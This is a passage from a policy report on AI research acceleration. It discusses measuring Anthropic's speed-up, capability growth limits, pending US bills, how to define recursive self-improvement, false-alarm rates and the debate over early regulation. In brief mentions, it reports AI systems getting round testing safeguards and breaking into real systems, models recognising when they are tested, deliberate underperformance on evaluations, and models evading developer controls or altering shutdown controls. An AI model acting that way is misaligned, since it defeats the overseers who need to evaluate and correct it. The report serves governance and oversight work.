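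The earliest plausible date for the trigger and the company's "imminently" statement are about three and a half months apart. If a statute had required, say, outside inspection from the day Anthropic crossed the threshold, the two sides could have spent those months arguing about whether it had.

Part of the dispute arises because "twice as fast" could refer to a capability index, to software progress or to the output of individual researchers. By Cotra's estimate, researchers must work at least four times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, so a company could truthfully report that its staff had doubled their output when overall progress was still far from twice as fast.

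The baseline matters just as much. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when Epoch AI's index started to rise 90% faster. Multiplying that earlier speed-up by METR's figure of 1.9 suggests that Anthropic is now improving its models about 3.6 times as fast as the industry did before spring 2024. This estimate is very rough because it mixes two indexes, but it would put the company far past the threshold. The right baseline depends on when AI began "contributing much" to research, and the threshold doesn't specify a date.

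The measurement is also noisy, so a trigger needs a standard of proof. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8:

- If the law asks whether a doubling is plausible, Anthropic has crossed the line.
- If it asks whether the best estimate is at least 2, this estimate falls just short, while METR's overall judgement of "about 2" sits on the line.
- If it asks for the whole interval to be above 2, the best estimate would have to reach about 2.5 first, assuming the interval kept its proportions.

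The third version would make the trigger take effect much later without changing its threshold. A hard trigger imposes all of its consequences at an estimate of 2.01 and none at 1.97, so a company has a strong reason to dispute small differences. The exact figure would matter less under a sliding scale, with the number of outside inspectors increasing gradually as the estimate rises above 1.5.

Anthropic itself collected the data, judged whether it had crossed the threshold, and could redact both its own report and METR's review of it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, it will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects companies to act on an obviously risky model that has not technically crossed one. A statute would stop a company from changing the threshold,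 but it wouldn't cover a risky model that hasn't crossed it. A legislature that writes triggers should therefore also keep some discretionary power for dangers it failed to describe.

A law that used Anthropic's threshold would therefore need to name the index, the baseline period and the standard of proof, and give the decision to someone outside the company. It would also need a rule for missing evidence. Otherwise a company could avoid the trigger by letting its tests go out of date.

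### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

Most of the hedges so far are meant to shorten the response time. Chan and colleagues also propose measures to slow AI progress. They argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

Their first priority is standard reporting, because a trigger works only if someone can observe the condition it depends on. Companies would report how much of their research AI performs, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Economists need the spending breakdown to estimate r, the returns to research effort. Governments could also require outside evaluation of a system before the company uses it internally. Chan and colleagues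 think the strongest duties are most justified for companies at the frontier of automated research, or above some meaningful level of it.

The second group of measures would control the pace of research. A government could make continued development depend on adequate monitoring, or on consulting more people outside the company. It could require companies to run automated research in isolated computer systems, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre without shutting down the rest. It could also limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period.

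For example, a regulator might allow gains of two points a month above a company's previous best model. That is about one and a half times the old trend, under which Anthropic's version of the capability index rose about 15.5 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than a model released two months earlier. The limit would have allowed only four, so Anthropic would have had to wait another two months before using the new model.

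If AI progress were held to one and a half times its earlier pace, AI would advance as much during a six-month response as it used to in nine months, and as much during a three-year response as it used to in four and a half years. Ordinary rulemaking would still fall well behind, though not as far as at double the pace.

A model's score can be measured only once the model exists, and by then thieves can steal it. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power a company gives to automated researchers, can take effect earlier, although better algorithms would gradually weaken it. A uniform growth limit would also stop other companies from catching up with whichever one was ahead when the limit began. The regulator could avoid this by applying the limit only to models stronger than any existing one.

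Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favourite. A trigger set at a published number that applies to everyone makes such favouritism harder, which is one advantage over the private negotiations that followed the June order against Anthropic.

### The bills before Congress

American legislators have begun to propose powers of this kind, but none of the five proposals below is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

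| Bill | What brings the power into effect | Main power | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | A model seems unacceptably dangerous; for emergency orders, a serious and immediate danger | Block or halt a model; limit growth in capabilities or inputs | Discussion draft; emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Refuse approval | Introduced by early December 2026 |
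| FRONTIER Act | The government considers a model dangerous | Block it, but set no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July 2026 and since revised |
| Human Control Over AI Act | A model improves itself recursively, or changes its own goals or controls | Ban the activity until safeguards exist and an agency approves; license training and deployment | Planned; summary released in September 2026 |
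| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system is superintelligent or has listed "precursor" traits | Outlaw it and pause advanced AI development | Introduced in September 2026 |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three they compare. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The MONITOR Act's trigger is a model's release, which is easy to identify but may come months after the company has started using the model in its own research.

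The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, would also let the regulator hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. Chan and colleagues proposed something similar in September. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, describes the bill as built to adapt as the technology changes.

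The bill's main weakness is its 18-month delay. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can complete AI research projects that take people months. If the pace of progress doubled, the delay would span what used to be three years of progress. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, but companies could start reporting figures they already collect much sooner. The White House is moving faster on auditing. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

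The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of the three. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post from July, reported that the Act's original version went from part of a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks, with sponsors from both parties. That is quick for Congress, though an introduced bill still has many steps to go through before it can pass.

*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ro Khanna that would instead begin with a ban on models that recursively improve themselves, and lift it once federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity. When a restriction starts only after a triggering event, a company can carry on while officials argue about the evidence. Under a ban like Khanna's, the company has to wait, so it has a strong reason to produce good evidence quickly. Khanna's bill would also put independent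 auditors inside every frontier laboratory and create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards.

The last bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the broadest. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to a November 2026 article in Reason, a libertarian magazine.

Anthropic has drafted a bill with a much higher bar. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a version in which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Safety advocates objected that this would make a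 dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under the leaked wording, the government could not act on a sudden acceleration in research, however large, until officials could connect it to a particular imminent disaster.

Few of these proposals contain a trigger as precise as the one in unemployment insurance. An official must still decide whether "serious and immediate danger" or "unacceptably dangerous" applies, so these triggers shorten the legal process more than the decision stage. The SAFE AI Act's growth limits could come closest to that precision if the regulator published the numbers before any company reached them.

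### Defining recursive self-improvement

A law that restricts recursive self-improvement has to distinguish it from routine AI development. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to do this and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can suggest lines of code to one team and run a whole research programme for another. Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit that has started a project on the question with a grant of $875,000. The institute notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should prompt closer monitoring.

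A literal definition of "self-improving AI" would cover far too much. A model that learns by trial and error improves by using its own output, so a carelessly worded ban could outlaw a standard training method. A definition based on AI-written code would cover every leading company, and probably a student who uses a coding assistant to adjust a small model. Reason made the same complaint about the Sanders–Casar bill in a headline saying it would criminalise today's AI.

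A narrow definition would be easy to avoid. If the law covered only systems that change their own weights without human involvement, a company could have its model design and train a separate successor while an employee clicked "approve" at each step. The feedback loop would be just as fast. Khanna's summary, which refers to models that change their core objectives or shutdown controls "on their own", may have the same problem. But the part about shutdown controls is easier to enforce, because a model doesn't need to access them for ordinary coding work, and logs can show whether it did.

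A better definition would probably depend on who makes the research decisions, and on what scale. For example, a law might apply when AI systems choose experiments, run them and build the results into the next model, without a person who has the time and knowledge to reject each change. It could exempt projects that use less than a certain amount of computing power. Such a law would cover a company whose agents ran the whole process for weeks, but not the student or a company whose AI wrote nearly all the code while researchers chose the experiments.

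The difficult case is a team whose agents choose and run experiments overnight and whose researchers review the results in the morning. People are still directing the work if the researchers often reject changes, but probably not if they approve 300 in one morning. Inspectors could check how long reviews take and how often they alter the outcome, a test similar to the earlier signpost for major research decisions.

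Instead of defining recursive self-improvement in this way, the SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as, in effect, a power to ban fully automated AI research. The dispute would then be over what counts as "meaningful", which seems preferable because an agency can usually revise its interpretation of a word faster than Congress can amend a statute.

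### How many alarms would be real?

Even a clearly defined trigger will sometimes go off by mistake. If the event it is meant to detect is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones.

Suppose a regulator checks five companies every quarter for a dangerous acceleration, and one is under way in 2% of the checks (the base rate). The trigger goes off in 90% of the real cases (the hit rate) and in 10% of the others (the false-alarm rate). In 1,000 checks, it goes off in 18 of the 20 real cases and 98 of the 980 others. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, or about 16%.

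In general, with a base rate b, a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f:

share of alarms that are real = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

| Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms in 1,000 checks | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 116 | 16% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 260 | 69% |

With 20 checks a year, the first trigger would produce about two false alarms a year and a real one roughly every three years. If each alarm shut down a company's research for months, companies would fight the law and legislators would probably repeal it before it caught anything. Sending in a team of inspectors instead would mean about two wasted visits a year, which is a trivial burden.

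The response can therefore come in two stages. The first alarm brings inspectors and tighter security, and the research stops only if the inspectors also find a problem. Suppose they recognise 90% of real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. Of the 116 alarms, they would confirm about 21, of which 16 would be real. Real cases would then make up 77% of confirmed alarms, compared with 16% of all alarms. However, the two stages together would miss about four of the 20 real cases, while the alarm alone would miss two.

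This calculation assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent of the trigger's. If the inspectors relied on the same saturated benchmarks or redacted company figures as the trigger, they would tend to repeat its errors. The second stage therefore needs different evidence, such as usage records or staff interviews.

The true base rate is unknown and may be rising. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that a doubled pace, at least, is no longer rare. At a base rate of 20%, more than two-thirds of the first trigger's alarms would be real, which could justify a much stronger immediate response. Legislators who can't tell whether 2% or 20% is closer could write the first stage into law now, since inspections are worthwhile at either rate, and let the regulator adjust the second stage as it learns how often the inspectors find something.

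## Should governments act before the evidence is in?

Legislators have to choose limits and inspection powers before anyone knows whether AI progress will accelerate sharply. Some heads of government, scientists and campaigners want action now, because a jump could leave no time to respond. Others want to learn more first, because early rules often regulate the wrong things. The two sides disagree much less about light, reversible measures, such as incident reporting, than about burdensome ones, such as a halt to recursive self-improvement.

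### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Policymakers who act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society "vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which deliberately recommends no policy.

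The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that if capabilities leapt suddenly, waiting for evidence could "even make mitigation impossible". If progress is gradual, a government that waits too long allows some avoidable harm and then catches up, which it may never be able to do after a sudden leap.

Waiting may not produce the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI companies keep much of the relevant information private, and that safety tests have become less reliable because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Their report covers research published before December 2025, so its evidence was about 11 months old when METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

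A law can take too long to write and still come too early. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy, and 81% thought AI development was likely to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next ten years. One expert said that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed.

### The case for acting early

The argument has three steps:

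1. A jump or a sharp acceleration could leave less warning time than a government needs to respond.
2. Some of the harm could be permanent, so the government could not correct its mistake afterwards.
3. Conclusive evidence may arrive only with the jump itself, so a government that waits for it will act too late.

The argument doesn't require a jump to be likely. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

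In an open letter on 14 September 2026, UN human rights chief Volker Türk warned that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). He also called voluntary self-regulation by AI companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

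A week later the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Its first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States or China. They pointed to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and to warnings that development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. They asked for three things:

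- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

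This is fairly mild. The leaders did not ask anyone to slow down, and the only response they tied to a capability threshold was to hold a meeting.

Three days later, civil-society groups asked for more. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), written with two other organisations, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". It argues that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that AI that improves itself would widen the gap. Companies currently set and judge their own limits, so the groups want governments to turn these into a common threshold that an independent party verifies. They also want a regulator that can make developers demonstrate safety before internal deployment, auditors who choose their own tests, and an international crisis system that includes ways to shut systems down.

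The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that signed the statement, has the longest list of demands. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) calls for licences before both development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. Countries would bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) also calls for investment in hardware verification, which could make a future agreement between the United States and China possible.

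Some company leaders share the worry. Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei told the UN that AI could be a risk to all of humanity if managed poorly.

British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", and asked countries to agree on a common limit for recursive self-improvement. As Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he relied on figures from the UK AI Security Institute, which had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the institute estimated the doubling time at under five months.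 An official using the earlier figure would have expected an eightfold increase to take two years, but at the newer rate it would take less than 15 months.

### The case for learning first

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht compares early AI regulation to the British defence of Singapore in the Second World War. The British had prepared heavy artillery against an attack from the sea, but the Japanese army came overland from the north.

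The EU AI Act is Leicht's main example. Legislators first designed it around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. When general-purpose models became the most important systems, legislators added rules for them late in the process, based on training compute and duties before deployment. Reasoning models and frequent updates then made those rules a poor fit too, which required further adjustments in the code of practice. Leicht thinks the compute thresholds in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had the same problem.

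A badly aimed rule does more than fail to help. Leicht worries that it could "calcify misguided barriers" and use up political capital that legislators will need later. Two other costs are common objections to early regulation:

**Regulation may favour large firms.** A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. California and New York reduce this burden on smaller developers by reserving their heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million. Requiring every developer to get a licence before starting work would increase it, which could help explain why some large companies are comfortable asking for regulation. The current laws are too new for anyone to measure the effect.

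Halting automated research may delay its benefits. If the research would produce a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year would lead to 100,000 more deaths. Those deaths would be irreversible too, so irreversible harm can be a reason against a halt as well as for one.

In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser use early steam trains to illustrate how easily regulators can worry about the wrong danger. Authorities feared that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. But the two scholars also reject waiting, which they compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. They argue that governments don't have to choose between acting badly now and acting too late, because they can pass a rule, learn from it and change it.

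This reply works well for most AI regulation, but it assumes that AI progresses gradually. A sudden jump in capabilities could do permanent damage before the government gets a second attempt at regulating.

Leicht concedes that new techniques can change what AI can do almost overnight, and that by the time their effects show up in jobs or economic growth, it may already be too late. Leicht therefore opposes a ban on state AI laws, and wants governments to take the easier steps while advocates look for better policy designs.

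Google DeepMind researchers take a middle position in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They accept that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but they don't consider "observe and mitigate" a viable option for severe harms. They propose working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. Deferring a risk is safest if the capability arrives gradually, and they expect AI progress usually won't involve large jumps as long as its inputs grow steadily.

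### How likely does a jump have to be?

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the probability of a jump, H the harm that an early measure would avert if a jump came, and C the cost of the measure if none came. For simplicity, ignore what the measure costs if a jump does come. Acting early is then worthwhile on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

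p = C / (C + H)

Suppose a strict five-year limit on automated AI research would cost $100 billion in lost benefits if no jump came, and would avert $900 billion of harm if one did. The break-even probability is 100 / 1,000, or 10%. A government that thought a jump more likely than that should adopt the limit. All the figures here are invented, but the way the answer changes is informative:

| Measure | Cost if no jump comes | Harm averted if one does | Break-even probability |
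|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit for five years | $100 billion | $900 billion | 10% |
| Strict limit with a one-in-four chance of hitting the right target | $100 billion | $225 billion | 31% |
| Strict limit, if a warning would come in time half the time | $100 billion | $450 billion | 18% |
| Strict limit that ends after a year if no jump is coming | $20 billion | $900 billion | 2% |
| Reporting and inspection only | $2 billion | $200 billion | 1% |

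Leicht's objection is in the second row. Legislators who don't know which technique will matter next may write a limit that doesn't cover it, so they need a much higher probability to justify the same cost.

The third row includes the value of waiting. Acting early gains nothing if a signpost would appear in time for the government to adopt the same limit later. If such a warning came in nine cases out of ten, the break-even probability would rise to 53%.

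The last two rows show why cheap, reversible measures are easier to justify. Ending the limit after a year cuts its cost by four-fifths, if the government can tell by then that no jump is coming. Reporting and inspection prevent much less harm in this example, but they cost so little that a 1% chance of a jump is enough to justify them.

### What if nobody knows the probability?

Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that the OECD's scenarios cover the same range and that the OECD thinks current evidence can't rule out any of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to check the estimates against. They don't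 want policymakers to act on these estimates.

They are right that the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. But a government that rejects the strict limit is acting as if the probability were below 10%, even if nobody states a number. Governments rarely need a precise estimate, though. Someone who thinks the probability is between 2% and 20% can support reporting and inspection without narrowing the range, but would have to narrow it to decide on the strict limit, because the range includes values above and below 10%.

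A good safety record doesn't prove that a technology is safe. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine safe launches in a row.

They also warn that demands for more evidence can be a delaying tactic. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used this tactic for decades, and AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers who would produce the evidence about AI. This is a reason to check who is asking for delay, but it doesn't make every request for evidence insincere.

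Very large harms create the opposite problem. If the jump in the example could do 100 times as much damage, the strict limit would break even at a probability of about 1 in 900. This explains why people who fear human extinction support costly measures at odds that others would dismiss. But the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable catastrophe, including precautions that contradict each other. Slowing down, for example, could also end badly if a more reckless developer took the lead. Supporters of a costly measure therefore need to show that a particular route to the harm is plausible and that the measure would block it.

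### What does a false alarm cost?

If a government imposes a strict limit and no jump follows, fewer people may believe its next warning. Suppose one false alarm makes legislators 20 percentage points less likely to act on a later, real jump, and the chance of such a jump is 10%. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × $900 billion, or $18 billion. Adding this to the cost of the strict limit raises the limit's break-even probability only from 10% to about 12%.

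The same loss matters much more for a cheap measure. If a government justified reporting and inspection by warning of an imminent emergency that never came, the cost would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion and the break-even probability from 1% to 9%. Officials should therefore introduce such measures as routine precautions, like fire inspections, and save dramatic warnings until the evidence is stronger.

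Nobody has good data on how much a false alarm about AI would damage credibility. The June 2026 order against Anthropic could have provided some, but the government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a false alarm.

### Can a government undo an early rule?

In the calculation, a strict limit that ends after a year has a break-even probability of 2%. That figure holds only if the government ends the limit on time, and institutions tend to prefer stability to revision, as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede. If there is an even chance that legislators will leave an unnecessary limit in place for all five years, its expected cost is $60 billion and the break-even probability is about 6%.

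An expiry date helps because legislators then have to act to keep the rule rather than to remove it. But a useful protection could also lapse during an uneventful year.

The EU postponed much of the AI Act before the rules took effect, which shows that a government can loosen an early AI law. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser note that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision to revise it. Governments can reverse a rule without anyone having learned that it was wrong, and lobbying may remove good rules as easily as bad ones.

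Some effects of a rule outlast it. A small company that closes because of a licensing requirement won't necessarily reopen when the requirement ends. Even so, a government can usually repeal a mistaken law more easily than it can recover stolen model weights.

### What both sides can accept

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing knowledge.

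They list 15 measures of this kind, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, documenting shutdown procedures and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one, although American states have since added several. In response to objections, they argue that the burden on developers is fairly light, since leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. They also argue that if the information later persuades legislators to pass stricter rules, that is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

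| Measure | People who want to act early | People who want to learn first |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Support | Support |
| Independent evaluation of models | Support | Support |
| More technical staff in government | Support | Support |
| Limits that start at a set threshold | Mostly support | Leicht doubts that tests are good enough |
| Licences before development | The Future of Life Institute supports them | Would postpone |
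| A halt to recursive self-improvement | Civil-society groups support it | Would postpone |

The agreement in the first three rows has some political support. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) records that six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups endorsed independent evaluation, incident reporting and common testing standards on 9 November. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google was not on the initial list. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. However, signing a declaration is much easier than obeying a law, and in September President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre.

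Process rules could also cover models that a company uses only internally. Casper and colleagues propose that developers register frontier systems whether or not they plan to release them. The joint statement's call for "pre-deployment" testing may miss these models, depending on what counts as deployment. Registration would be a modest addition to the statement and address the main gap in current law.

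Leicht thinks limits that start at a threshold work poorly in practice, though they seem a natural compromise because they impose little burden until the evidence arrives. A vague condition leaves companies unsure what the law requires, while a precise one gives developers a reason to train for the test or have their models deliberately underperform. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing at first. Measuring whether a threshold has been crossed is a real problem, as Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research showed, but better access and independent tests would reduce it.

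The halt is harder to settle because the two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof. AI Safety Connect wants developers to show that recursive self-improvement is safe before they continue, while Leicht wants legislators to know what they are regulating before they write comprehensive rules. Most of the countries that signed the September statement also have few leading AI developers, so a halt that applied only within their borders would prevent very little harm.

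Reporting and inspection could make a timely warning more likely and so weaken the case for an immediate halt. But in the earlier example, even a government with a standing technical team needed 22.5 months to make an ordinary rule. People who want to wait for evidence therefore have a strong reason to support faster legal powers now, because otherwise the government could get the evidence in time and still act too late.
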